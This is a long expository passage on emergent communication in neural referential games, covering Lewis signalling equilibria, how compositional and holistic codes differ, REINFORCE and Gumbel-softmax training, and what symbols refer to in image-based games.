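# Emergent communication in referential games, and whether the codes neural agents invent are compositional

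## The game, its many solutions, and what compositional means

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning that studies how artificial agents, usually small neural networks, come to communicate without being given a language. Researchers put untrained networks in a situation where one has information that another needs, let them exchange symbols that initially mean nothing, and train them only on whether they succeed at the task. The networks tend to arrive at a working code, a shared mapping from things to messages. Many authors call it an emergent language or protocol. In the most common set-up, the referential game, one network (the sender) sees an item and sends a short message, and a second network (the receiver) has to pick that item out from several candidates.

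English speakers who know "red" and "square" can talk about a red square without learning a separate name for it. A pair of networks might also build messages from reusable parts, or it might give every item an unrelated label. The main question here is which of these happens, and under what conditions.

The oldest reason people care about the answer is that it may help explain how human language began. Early speech left no fossils, and Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, describe how linguists turned to simulated agents to test ideas about it. More recently, *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) models how a shared code arises in populations of bee-like agents. Engineers want machines that can communicate with one another and with people, which Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) describe as the long-run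 goal in *Emergent Language*, a review of 181 publications. They date the surge of interest to 2016–2018, when researchers moved from hand-built simulations to reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward.

Another motive for this research is to make networks easier to interpret. In *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, a survey published in May 2026, Bailey, Child and Weyde argue that a network able to turn a continuous input, such as a picture, into combinations of discrete symbols might reason in ways that people can inspect. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) attempts this with a training scheme that borrows from theories of language evolution. Bailey and colleagues consider large language models poor subjects for the question because these models have already absorbed enormous amounts of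 compositional text. The networks trained from scratch instead are small. Most of the interesting results in the survey come from networks with fewer than six million parameters, and Bailey and colleagues warn that small models in simple environments may not support general conclusions.

### One round of the game

*Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical version of the game. Every item has a few attributes, such as colour and shape, and each attribute takes one of a fixed number of values.

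1. The experimenter picks a target from the set of items and shows it to the sender alone.
2. The sender produces a message, which is a sequence of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The symbols are only index numbers, and nothing ties symbol 3 to red or to anything else.
3. The receiver gets the message along with a set of candidates: the target and some wrong items, the distractors. The experimenter shuffles them, so that their order gives nothing away.
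4. The receiver scores each candidate against the message and chooses one.
5. If the choice is the target, both networks earn a reward of 1. Otherwise both earn 0.

Over many rounds, training adjusts both networks to raise the reward, without specifying which messages the sender should send. Ren and colleagues used between 2 and 30 candidates, so a receiver that ignored the message would be right 50% of the time with 2 candidates and about 3% of the time with 30. Bailey and colleagues report games with thousands of distractors, and games with none, in which the receiver gets a single item and must decide whether it is the one the sender meant.

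### Where the game comes from

The design goes back to the philosopher David Lewis and his 1969 book on convention. Lewis was answering an old puzzle. If words have their meanings by convention, how did people agree on the convention before they had words? Bertrand Russell remarked that one can hardly imagine speechless elders meeting in parliament to settle on calling a cow a cow, and W. V. Quine asked what a convention could be where nobody had thought of convening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention records both objections and notes that some philosophers concluded from them that language does not rest on convention.

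Lewis replied that conventions need no agreement. In *Convention*, he initially defines a convention as a regularity that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow if the others do. In one of his examples, the telephone exchange in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents fell into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well if everyone had shared it.

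Signals fit the same pattern. In 1775 a Boston sexton, Robert Newman, hung one lantern in a church if British troops were setting out by land and two if by sea, and Paul Revere raised the alarm accordingly. The signals would have worked just as well with their meanings swapped, as long as both men made the swap.

Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, gives the game in its modern form. Chance picks one of N states of the world. The sender observes the state and sends one of N signals; the receiver observes only the signal and performs one of N acts. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get 1 if the receiver performs it and 0 if not. The solutions of interest are Nash equilibria. These are pairs of rules, one for each player, such that neither player can do better by changing its own rule while the other stays put, as *Content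 in Simple Signalling Systems* explains. With three states, the game has equilibria of very different quality:

| Equilibrium | Sender: state → signal | Receiver: signal → act | Success if states are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling system | 1→3, 2→2, 3→1 | 1→3, 2→2, 3→1 | always |
| Partial pooling | 1→3, 2→1, 3→1 | 1→3, 2→3, 3→1 | two times in three |
| Pooling | 1→1, 2→1, 3→1 | 1→3, 2→3, 3→3 | one time in three |

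In a signalling system every state has its own signal and the receiver always acts correctly. Permuting the signals gives another system that is just as good, so there are 3! = 6 of them, and the meaning of a signal depends on which one the players have settled on. Under pooling, the sender ignores the state and the receiver ignores the signal. This can persist because neither can do better by changing alone. Partial pooling lies in between: states 2 and 3 share a signal, and the receiver chooses the best act it can without knowing which of the two occurred.

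Skyrms shows that learners do not always escape the bad equilibria, even though everybody would gain from doing so. He uses replicator dynamics, a limiting case of reinforcement learning in which strategies spread in proportion to their success. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system. If one state is much more likely than the other, or if there are three states, a non-negligible share of starting points ends in pooling or partial pooling. These results concern idealised populations and do not transfer directly to neural networks, but they show that a shared interest in being understood does not guarantee a perfect code.

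LaCroix notes in *Biology and Compositionality* that machine-learning papers often call Lewis's game a referential game. In the modern version, the receiver looks at actual candidates, whereas Lewis's receiver chose from a fixed menu of acts. The messages also usually have several symbols. Lewis's signals were single units, so they had no parts that could carry separate meanings.

Zubek and colleagues argue that the template encourages researchers to treat meaning as a mapping between signals and things, and so to neglect interaction, ambiguity and much else that people do with language. They note that Lewis used the word "coordination" 138 times in his book and "information" 11 times. Their criticism is a good reason for caution about how much these games can reveal about human language, but it matters less for the narrower question of what structure a mapping has.

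### Vectors or images, choosing or rebuilding

Experimenters vary two things before any learning starts. One is the input to the networks, which in the simplest case is an attribute vector. With four colours and four shapes, a red circle becomes eight numbers, four for colour (1 for red, 0 for the others) and four for shape (1 for circle, 0 for the others). The attributes are already separated. Images are harder because the networks must learn to separate colour and shape from the pixels. Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 18 used only attribute vectors, 11 used images or similar raw input, and 5 used both. A finding that networks "describe colour and shape" is therefore weaker if their input already listed colour and shape separately.

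The other choice is the receiver's task. In the reconstruction game, the receiver sees no candidates and must rebuild the item from the message. Bailey and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then restores it, but here the compressed form is a sequence of symbols. Nine of their 34 studies used reconstruction alone, 21 used the referential game alone, one used both, and three used richer interactive environments.

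Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) define the two games formally in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*. The target is x, the sender's message is S(x) and the receiver is R. In the referential game, which they call discrimination, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability that R assigns to the correct candidate. In their version of the reconstruction game, the loss is ‖R(S(x)) − x‖², the squared distance between the receiver's answer and the target.

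The difference matters when there are fewer messages than items. With sixteen coloured shapes and four messages, one code could name the colour and ignore the shape. Another could group items that share neither colour nor shape, so that a single message covers the red circle, the blue square, the green triangle and the yellow star. In a referential game with one distractor, drawn at random from all sixteen items, the distractor falls in the target's group a quarter of the time under either code. The receiver then has to guess, but it is right in all other cases, so both codes succeed 7 times in 8.

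In the reconstruction game, the two messages lead to different errors. A receiver given the colour can rebuild the colour slots exactly but can only predict the average for the shape slots, so its average squared error is 0.75. A receiver given the jumbled message can only predict the average for every slot, so its error is 1.5, the same as with no message.

Ben Zion and colleagues prove the general result. They call a code semantically consistent if two items that share a message are, on average, closer together than two items taken at random. If the receiver can learn any rule, every optimal reconstruction code has this property, but an optimal referential code need not, at least when the experimenter draws distractors independently. Their experiments on simple shapes and handwritten digits agreed with most of the theory. The result depends on scoring guesses by their distance from the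 target. If a reconstruction game counts only exact hits, the two codes in the example tie again, at one in four. Any code that gives every item its own message is trivially consistent.

### Compositional and holistic codes

The standard definition of compositionality comes from the philosophy of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the expression means. Defenders of this principle appeal to two facts about human speakers. People understand a vast number of sentences they have never encountered (productivity), and someone who understands one sentence can usually understand others that recombine its parts (systematicity). For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".

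Applying the principle to a trained pair of networks means checking whether the symbols in a message have meanings of their own. The table below gives two codes for combinations of four colours and four shapes. Each message has two symbols, drawn from a, b, c and d. Each cell shows the compositional code's message first and the holistic code's second.

| | Circle | Square | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
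| **Red** | aa / cb | ab / ad | ac / ba | ad / dd |
| **Blue** | ba / bc | bb / ca | bc / db | bd / ab |
| **Green** | ca / da | cb / bb | cc / cd | cd / ac |
| **Yellow** | da / aa | db / dc | dc / bd | dd / cc |

In the compositional code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so eight dictionary entries and a rule about order cover all sixteen items. In the holistic code, the individual symbols have no meaning of their own. An initial "a" appears with all four colours and with three of the four shapes, and the only full description of the code is a list of sixteen entries. With five attributes of ten values each, a compositional code needs 50 entries and a holistic one needs 100,000.

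The two codes also differ in what a newcomer could learn from a sample. Someone who had seen fifteen cells of the compositional code could fill in the last. The holistic code offers no such help in general, because, as De Ponte et al. (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, put it, one part of an arbitrary mapping probably holds no information about the rest. (With fifteen cells known, elimination would supply the sixteenth. With eight known it would not get anyone far.)

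A holistic code technically satisfies the principle of compositionality, since a message with no meaningful parts can be treated as one long word. Researchers want a stronger condition, in which symbols carry meanings that combine in a regular way. Ren and colleagues define this precisely for small cases. They call a code unambiguous if every item has its own message, compositional if it also uses separate symbols for separate attributes and combines them systematically, and holistic if it is unambiguous but not compositional. A code that uses the same message for every item is degenerate. Their holistic class includes codes with a good deal of partial structure. A definition that assigns one position to each attribute would also miss codes with free word order or synonyms. Researchers disagree about how to measure compositionality in codes that are only partly regular.

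LaCroix thinks compositionality is the wrong target, at least for researchers who want to learn from biology. Compositional signals are extremely rare among animals. The best candidates come from a few species of African monkey, with nothing similar among the great apes. If language evolved gradually, we would expect to find precursors, so LaCroix infers that gradual evolution was not leading towards compositionality. The argument depends on the premise of gradual evolution, and it applies mainly to research on the origins of language. Engineers who want messages that other agents can learn quickly still have reason to care about compositional codes.

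### How many codes win

The difficulty lies in the reward. With the sixteen coloured shapes and sixteen possible messages, there are 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, ways to assign a message to each item, and most of them give some items the same message. Only 16!, or about 2.09 × 10¹³, are one-to-one. This is roughly one in 880,000, so the reward does rule out most assignments.

Among the survivors it has no preference. Any one-to-one code lets a capable receiver identify the target every time, in the referential game and the reconstruction game alike. To count the compositional ones, choose which position carries colour (2 ways), assign the four symbols to the four colours (4! ways), and assign the four symbols in the other position to the four shapes (4! again). That makes 2 × 24 × 24 = 1,152 codes, about one in 18 billion of those that earn full reward. Formulas from Ren and colleagues give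 the same figures, and with v values per attribute they reduce to (v²)! one-to-one codes and 2(v!)² compositional ones:

| Items | One-to-one codes | Compositional codes | Compositional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 24 | 8 | 1 in 3 |
| 3 × 3 | 362,880 | 72 | 1 in 5,040 |
| 4 × 4 | about 2.09 × 10¹³ | 1,152 | 1 in 18 billion |
| 8 × 8 | about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹ | about 3.3 × 10⁹ | 1 in 4 × 10⁷⁹ |

The last row matches the items in Ren and colleagues' main experiments and the smallest channel they tried. Compositional codes are still rare under a looser definition. If a four-by-four code needs only one position that reliably names one attribute, while the other symbol may mean something different each time, about 31.8 million codes qualify, or one in 657,000.

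The count shows that the reward would not cause networks to learn a compositional code, but it does not predict how often they will learn one. Networks do not choose codes at random, and a network that found regular mappings easier to learn could arrive at a compositional code far more often than once in 18 billion attempts. Ren and colleagues also note, when they model training, that both kinds of code are unambiguous, so performance in the game cannot tell them apart. *Emergent Communication* (2022) splits the objective into an information loss, which measures whether each message refers to a unique item, and a co-adaptation loss, which measures how well the sender's and receiver's interpretations match. Neither term refers to the parts of a message.

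Theories of language evolution make much the same prediction. They distinguish two pressures on a language, to be expressive (able to tell many things apart) and to be simple and learnable. According to *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022), a language under only the pressure to be expressive would become holistic, one under only the pressure to be simple would become degenerate, and compositional structure is a compromise between the two pressures. The need to succeed in a referential game creates only the pressure to be expressive. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) reports that trained pairs have produced codes that function but are often not compositional.

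A preference for compositional codes has to come from somewhere else, and could come from the learners, the channel or the game. The learners may find some mappings easier than others, or the experimenter may keep replacing them with new ones that must learn the code from examples. If the channel has a vocabulary of sixteen symbols, one symbol could name each coloured shape and the agents would not need to combine symbols. Bailey and colleagues conclude that a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings is clearly necessary, though by the counts above it is not sufficient. In the game, the choice of distractors determines what a message has to convey. If every distractor differs from the target in colour, a pair of agents that never mentions shape will earn full reward.

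## How two networks learn a code made of discrete symbols

Neural networks usually learn through many small changes to their weights, the adjustable numbers inside them. After a batch of examples, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates the gradient, which describes how a slight change to each weight would change the error. Training then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the error. Messages made of discrete symbols interfere with this method, because no slight change turns symbol 3 into symbol 4. The two main ways around this problem differ in speed, noise, and how far they keep the sender and receiver separate as learners.

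### One round through the networks

Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, trained a pair of agents whose design is still typical. The sender first encodes the target as a vector, which is a list of numbers. For pictures it uses a convolutional network, which passes small filters over the image and condenses their outputs. For attribute vectors a single layer is enough. A recurrent network then takes the encoded target and writes the message step by step, updating a memory as it goes.

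At each step the recurrent network gives every symbol in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits s₁, s₂, … into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The sender draws one symbol at random according to these probabilities, feeds it back into the recurrent network as the next input, and repeats this until it draws a stop symbol or reaches the maximum message length.

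The receiver encodes every candidate with the same kind of encoder, but with its own weights. A second recurrent network reads the message and produces a single vector z. The receiver scores each candidate by the dot product of z and the candidate's vector (multiplying matching entries and adding the results). Suppose z is (1, 2) and the vectors of three candidates are (0.5, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0.5). The scores are 2.5, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. During training, the receiver draws its choice from these probabilities. In testing, both agents take the most probable option at every step. The choice receives the usual reward of 1 or 0.

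The set-up has changed little since. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses a simpler encoder and a GRU, a type of recurrent network, and describes its set-up as about as "vanilla" as anything in the literature. It runs on *EGG*, software that Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) released partly so that linguists without a machine-learning background could run such games. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are rare in this research. Bailey and colleagues found recurrent networks in almost every study with messages of several symbols. Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, advise newcomers to stick to basic architectures, because the task, the data and the training objective usually matter more.

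### Why a sampled symbol blocks the gradient

Backpropagation works within each agent but not through the random draw of a symbol between them. Suppose a small change to a weight raises the sender's probability of drawing symbol 2 from 0.300 to 0.301. In all but about one draw in a thousand, the same symbol comes out and the receiver's answer stays the same. In the remaining case the symbol changes, and the answer may change completely. The error is therefore flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its slope is either zero or undefined.

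The average reward over all possible messages changes smoothly with the sender's probabilities, so a useful gradient exists. Calculating it exactly would mean running the receiver on every possible message, and with 10,000 symbols and 14 positions there are 10⁵⁶ of them. Practical methods estimate the gradient from the one message the sender sent.

Only the sender needs a special training method. The receiver takes the message as an ordinary input, and the experimenter can give it the right answer after each round, so backpropagation works as usual.

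### REINFORCE

One remedy dates from 1992 and comes from reinforcement learning. REINFORCE treats the message as an action, and makes it more likely if the reward was better than expected and less likely if it was worse:

update = (R − b) × ∇ log p(m)

Here R is the reward, p(m) is the probability the sender gave to the message m, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the sender's weights. The baseline b is an estimate of the expected reward, usually the average reward over recent rounds.

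Suppose the sender's message is a single symbol from a vocabulary of three, with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The sender draws the second symbol, the receiver picks the target and earns a reward of 1, and the recent average reward is 0.4. For softmax probabilities, the gradient of log p with respect to the logits is 1 minus the symbol's probability for the symbol drawn, and the negative of its probability for each of the others, which gives (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2). Multiplying by the reward minus its average, R − b = 0.6, gives (−0.30, 0.42, −0.12). If the logits move by this amount, the probabilities become about (0.37, 0.45, 0.18), and the second symbol is now the most likely. If the receiver had chosen wrongly, the factor would have been −0.4 and the second symbol would have become less likely.

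A single draw can mislead. Suppose that only the second symbol leads the receiver to the target. The sender's possible updates are then:

| Symbol drawn | Probability | Reward | Update to the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | (−0.20, 0.12, 0.08) |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | (−0.30, 0.42, −0.12) |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | (0.20, 0.12, −0.32) |
| Weighted average | | | (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) |

The average update equals the true gradient, so the method is called unbiased, but individual updates vary widely. For instance, drawing the third symbol makes the useless first symbol more attractive. The baseline leaves the average unchanged and, in this example, cuts the total variance from 0.16 to 0.08.

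Longer messages make the noise worse. The log-probability of a message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its symbols, so one reward multiplies all of them. After a success, every symbol in the message becomes more likely, including any that contributed nothing.

A lucky early success can also trap the sender by making one symbol more likely. The sender then draws that symbol more often and may never try the alternatives enough to judge them. The usual safeguard is an entropy bonus, a term added to the objective that favours spread-out probabilities. Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 1.03 for (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and only 0.11 for (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Lazaridou and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.01 for the sender and 0.001 for the receiver, both tiny compared with the reward of 1. According to *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019), a small bonus for the sender was crucial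 to successful training but a large one prevented communication, presumably because a sender forced to stay nearly random cannot settle on a code.

Not all models use all of these parts. The newest model discussed here, from *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026), uses REINFORCE with no baseline. A failed round has R = 0, so the sender does not change. Only the receiver learns from it. One update makes the receiver more likely to choose the correct item, and another, with a smaller weight, makes it more likely to produce the symbol it heard. This bias is deliberate, so that the sender's choice counts as valid and the receiver adapts to it.

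### Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through step

The other remedy replaces the random draw with a differentiable operation. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from an older method of drawing samples. For each symbol, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes g = −log(−log u), called Gumbel noise, and adds it to the symbol's log-probability. It then chooses the symbol with the largest total, which selects each symbol with exactly its original probability. The advantage is that all the randomness is in g, which does not depend on the network's weights.

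Choosing the largest total is still a jump, so Jang and colleagues put a softmax in its place:

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The result is a blend of symbols, and the temperature τ controls how blurred it is. Take the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) again, with noise of (−0.2, 1.1, 0.3). The second symbol has the largest total. At different temperatures the formula gives:

| Temperature | Blend of symbols | Slope of the second entry with respect to its own logit |
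|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.32, 0.38, 0.30) | 0.05 |
| 1 | (0.26, 0.57, 0.17) | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | (0.16, 0.77, 0.07) | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | (0.00, 1.00, 0.00) | 0.004 |

At a low temperature, the output is very close to a discrete symbol, but the gradient is usually almost zero. When two symbols nearly tie, the gradient can instead be very large, reaching 2.5 at a temperature of 0.1. Jang and colleagues started training at a high temperature and lowered it gradually.

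With blended messages, the receiver learns to read blends but is then tested on real symbols. The straight-through version avoids this mismatch. On the way forward, the sender sends the actual symbol, here (0, 1, 0). On the way back, training uses the blend's slopes, as if the sender had sent the blend.

The receiver's gradient can then carry information about symbols the sender never sent. Suppose backpropagation through the receiver shows that more of symbol 3 in the message would reduce the error, while changing the amounts of the other two symbols would have no effect. At a temperature of 1, the update raises the logit of symbol 3 by 0.14 and lowers the others by 0.04 and 0.10. With REINFORCE, the sender would learn this only after drawing symbol 3 and succeeding with it.

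Straight-through updates are biased, so even the average of many differs from the true gradient. In *Beyond ReinMax*, Wang and Bui (2026) explain why this happens with the simplest straight-through method. On average, it measures the slope of the error at the symbol sent and extends it in a straight line to the other symbols, although the receiver's real response to them may be quite different. A newer method, ReinMax, averages the slopes at both ends of the line, which reduces the bias but makes the estimates noisier. In one of Wang and Bui's measurements, the standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 7.4. They propose two variants of ReinMax that reduce the noise, and tested them on autoencoders with a discrete code, which are closely related to the reconstruction game. The variants have yet to be shown to work between two agents.

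### The two methods on photographs

In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) compared the two remedies in a demanding referential game. Earlier neural agents had mostly sent single symbols, but this sender could send up to 14 per message from a vocabulary of 10,000. The receiver had to find the target among 127 distractors, so guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. The game used everyday photographs from the COCO collection, with more than 74,000 for training and more than 40,000 others for the final test. Both agents used LSTMs, another type of recurrent network, and received each photograph as a vector produced by an existing image-recognition network.

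Their loss differed slightly from the 0-or-1 reward. It added a penalty for each distractor unless the target's score exceeded the distractor's by at least 1. REINFORCE used this loss as its learning signal, with a moving-average baseline and a rescaling step to keep the signal's size steady.

REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates as straight-through Gumbel-softmax, and its codes communicated less well except when messages had a single symbol, where they did better. Havrylov and Titov speculate that in this easier setting an unbiased gradient estimate mattered more than a low-variance one. This fits the arithmetic above, since each reward then has to be credited to only one symbol. Allowing longer messages made straight-through training converge in fewer updates, even though the number of possible messages grew enormously. REINFORCE showed no clear trend with length.

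They also checked whether the biased straight-through gradient pointed in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. To do this, they nudged the weights slightly forward and back along the straight-through direction and measured the loss each time. They estimated that, after the first 400 updates, the angle between the two gradients was less than 90 degrees more than 99% of the time.

The margin over REINFORCE may be partly due to how they ran it. They searched a wide range of learning rates but mention no entropy bonus, which *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* later found crucial for this kind of training. Later researchers also used a hybrid that trains the receiver by backpropagation and only the sender by REINFORCE. In the preliminary tests of *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), it converged faster and more stably than either pure method.

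Havrylov and Titov also tried blended messages without the straight-through step. Success fell by up to 20% when the agents switched from blends in training to discrete symbols in testing. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2022), in *Emergent Quantized Communication*, later confirmed that agents trained on blends do much worse than agents that can send unrestricted numbers. They instead let the sender produce a vector of ordinary numbers and rounded each entry to one of a few levels. Even with two levels, a long enough message did almost as well as unrestricted numbers. But a rounded vector holds many symbols at once, so it can carry far more information than one symbol from a vocabulary. For example, a hundred entries with two levels each allow 2¹⁰⁰ different vectors.

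Havrylov and Titov inspected a small sample of messages from a pair of agents limited to five symbols per message. They chose a random photograph of an animal and collected other photographs whose messages began with the same one, two or three symbols. Messages beginning with 5747 went with animals, and those beginning with 5747 5747 7125 went with a particular type of bear. Messages with 5747 in third place matched no obvious category, so position mattered. Food photographs showed a similar pattern. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) cites 5261 2250 5211, in which the first symbol marks food, the second baked food and the third pizza.

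This is a hierarchical code, in which each symbol narrows down the category set by the ones before it, as in a library shelf mark. It has structure that a holistic code lacks, but it falls short of the compositional code for coloured shapes, in which the symbol for "square" keeps its meaning whatever the colour. In a shelf mark, the third digit may mean one thing under history and another under chemistry. Havrylov and Titov note that natural language achieves compositionality by other principles. The categories may come largely from the image-recognition network, whose vectors already separated bears from pizzas before the game began.

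They also found signs of paraphrase. For a given picture, the sender spread its probability over many messages, and the spread widened as the allowed length grew, which implies that several messages could identify the same picture. The pattern was stronger under straight-through training than under REINFORCE.

A further test measured how much the most important symbol contributed to a message by deleting each symbol in turn and recording the fall in the probability of the target. The largest fall averaged 0.193 for the invented code. It averaged 0.287 for a receiver trained on human captions, since a caption usually has a noun that matters more than the other words. The researchers thought the invented symbols behaved more like letters or syllables than like words. Pushing the sender towards messages with the statistics of English raised the figure to 0.258, but the success rate fell from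 95.65% to 52.51%, the same as with real captions.

### Two learners, or one network

Whichever method trains the sender, both agents change at once. Suppose symbol 5 currently leads the receiver to pick red things. The sender finds that 5 earns reward for red targets and starts using it that way more often. Meanwhile, the receiver has been learning from a batch in which 5 happened to go mostly with circles, and a few updates later the symbol earns reward for circles instead. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the same action in the same situation keeps earning the same reward on average. That assumption fails here because each agent is part of the other's environment and keeps changing.

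Lazaridou and colleagues report that training from raw pixels was unstable and that some of their runs never converged. Very large games need extra terms in the objective to keep learning steady. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) points out that these games have many equilibria, that standard training methods are not guaranteed to reach the best one, and that researchers have seldom analysed how fast they converge. Neural networks can therefore also end up in Skyrms's pooling equilibria. Even when a pair does converge, each agent may have adapted to the other's quirks, which becomes apparent when an untrained agent replaces one of them.

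Passing gradients through the channel makes training more like ordinary deep learning, with one error and one set of weights to adjust. One objection is that the agents are then no longer separate. Lazaridou and Baroni argue that when agents exchange continuous vectors, the vector is just another layer, so the two agents amount to "a single large network" in which each part has access to the other's internal states. Discrete symbols restore the separation, because each agent then has to treat the other as part of the outside world and learn from reward alone.

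Straight-through Gumbel-softmax falls between these cases. Its messages are discrete, but during training the sender still receives slopes calculated inside the receiver. Bailey and colleagues consider this hard to justify in experiments meant to mimic the emergence of language among animals, and Toquebiau and colleagues exclude it from their model, along with any other sharing of internal information. Human listeners give speakers more feedback than right or wrong, through puzzled looks and questions, but they never supply a slope for every word the speaker might have used.

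The objection is a strong one against claims about how language began, but it matters less to an engineer who only wants a discrete code that works. Researchers still use different methods. Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 16 used straight-through Gumbel-softmax, 11 used REINFORCE, four used the hybrid, and three used several methods or a different one. The straight-through method has become less common, though, and only three of the 11 studies dated 2022 or later used it.

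Nobody has shown that the choice of training method decides whether a code becomes compositional. Bailey and colleagues list compositional codes from both kinds of training. They see a slight hint in favour of reinforcement learning in a 2023 experiment in which new senders learned by imitating a community of trained ones. The new senders that learned by reinforcement leaned more towards codes that give similar items similar messages. But that experiment was about copying existing codes, and a pair that starts from nothing may behave differently.

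## What the symbols refer to in games with images

A code can only be compositional if its symbols stand for something. When the input is an attribute vector, an experimenter can check whether a symbol goes with red or with square. A photograph has many more properties, from the animal in it to the brightness of one corner, and agents can win the game using any property that separates the target from the distractors. They can therefore develop a task-specific code, one that works in the game without tracking stable properties of the items. Games with photographs have produced the clearest examples of such codes, along with some ways of discouraging them.

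### One symbol for two photographs

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, with 100 photographs of each. In each round, they drew two concepts and one photograph of each, and randomly chose one photograph as the target. An existing image-recognition network turned the photographs into vectors. The sender received both vectors, always with the target first, and sent a single symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver got the symbol and the same two vectors in random order, so guessing the target would succeed half the time.

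They tried two designs of sender. The "agnostic" sender fed both vectors into an ordinary network, while the "informed" sender had a built-in tendency to combine them entry by entry. Both won almost every round after training with REINFORCE, but they used very different numbers of symbols:

| Sender | Vocabulary | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Purity above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 100 | 58 | 100% | 46% | 27 points |
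| Informed | 10 | 10 | 100% | 35% | 18 points |
| Agnostic | 100 | 2 | 99% | 21% | 15 points |
| Agnostic | 10 | 2 | 99% | 20% | 15 points |

Purity measures how consistently a symbol goes with one kind of thing. The concepts fall into 20 broad categories, such as mammal and weapon. The researchers grouped the concepts by the symbol the sender used most for each one, then calculated the share that belonged to the most common category in their group. Smaller groups tend to have higher purity by chance, so the last column subtracts the purity of a random assignment that uses each symbol just as often.

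Lazaridou and colleagues took these scores as a sign that the symbols captured general concepts. They interpreted the agnostic sender's two symbols as separating living from non-living things, though noisily.

The success rates cast doubt on that reading. Suppose one symbol meant "living" and the other "non-living", and each covered half of the photographs. Half the time, two random photographs would fall in the same category and the receiver would have to guess, so it could succeed at most 75% of the time. It succeeded 99% of the time, so the sender's choice of symbol must have depended on the distractor as well as the target. By the same arithmetic, ten fixed names would allow at most 95% success, but the informed sender with ten symbols reached 100%.

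A sender that sees both photographs can win by comparing them. One symbol could mean that the target has more of some property than the distractor, and the other that it has less. Two symbols are then enough for near-perfect play, but neither names what is in the photograph, so the same dog could get one symbol when the distractor is a chair and the other when it is a lamp.

To push the agents towards concepts, the researchers changed the game so the two agents saw different photographs of the same things. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The informed sender still reached 100%, and the agnostic one reached 92% or 98%, depending on the vocabulary. In the informed sender's matching runs with 100 symbols, purity rose from 41% to 45%, but purity above chance fell from 23 points to 21. Purity above chance fell in three of the four set-ups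 overall, so the results are weak evidence that the change produced more concept-like symbols.

They also trained the sender half of the time on the game and half of the time on labeling images with 100 English names, one for each symbol. The sender then used 88 symbols in the game, and purity rose to 70%. When the target had one of the taught labels, the sender chose that label 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance.

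For a test with people, they retrained the agents on a different collection of images, most of which showed nothing that the 100 names describe. They replaced each symbol with its English name and asked people which of two images it fitted better. People chose the sender's target 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. All ten people who saw "dolphin" chose a stretch of sea. This shows that a little teaching makes a code partly readable beyond the taught labels, but the test did not cover codes that arise from the game alone.

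### Success on random noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt both versions of the game with the informed sender and 100 symbols. They wanted to know how the agents represented the photographs internally. Each agent converts the image vector it receives into a vector of its own, and the two agents' vectors are not directly comparable. The researchers therefore used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience:

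1. Calculate how similar each pair of images is according to the sender's vectors.
2. Do the same with the receiver's vectors.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities.

A score of 1 means both agents order the pairs of images in the same way, and a score near 0 means no relation. The method can also compare an agent with its input. Later researchers call this kind of agreement representational alignment.

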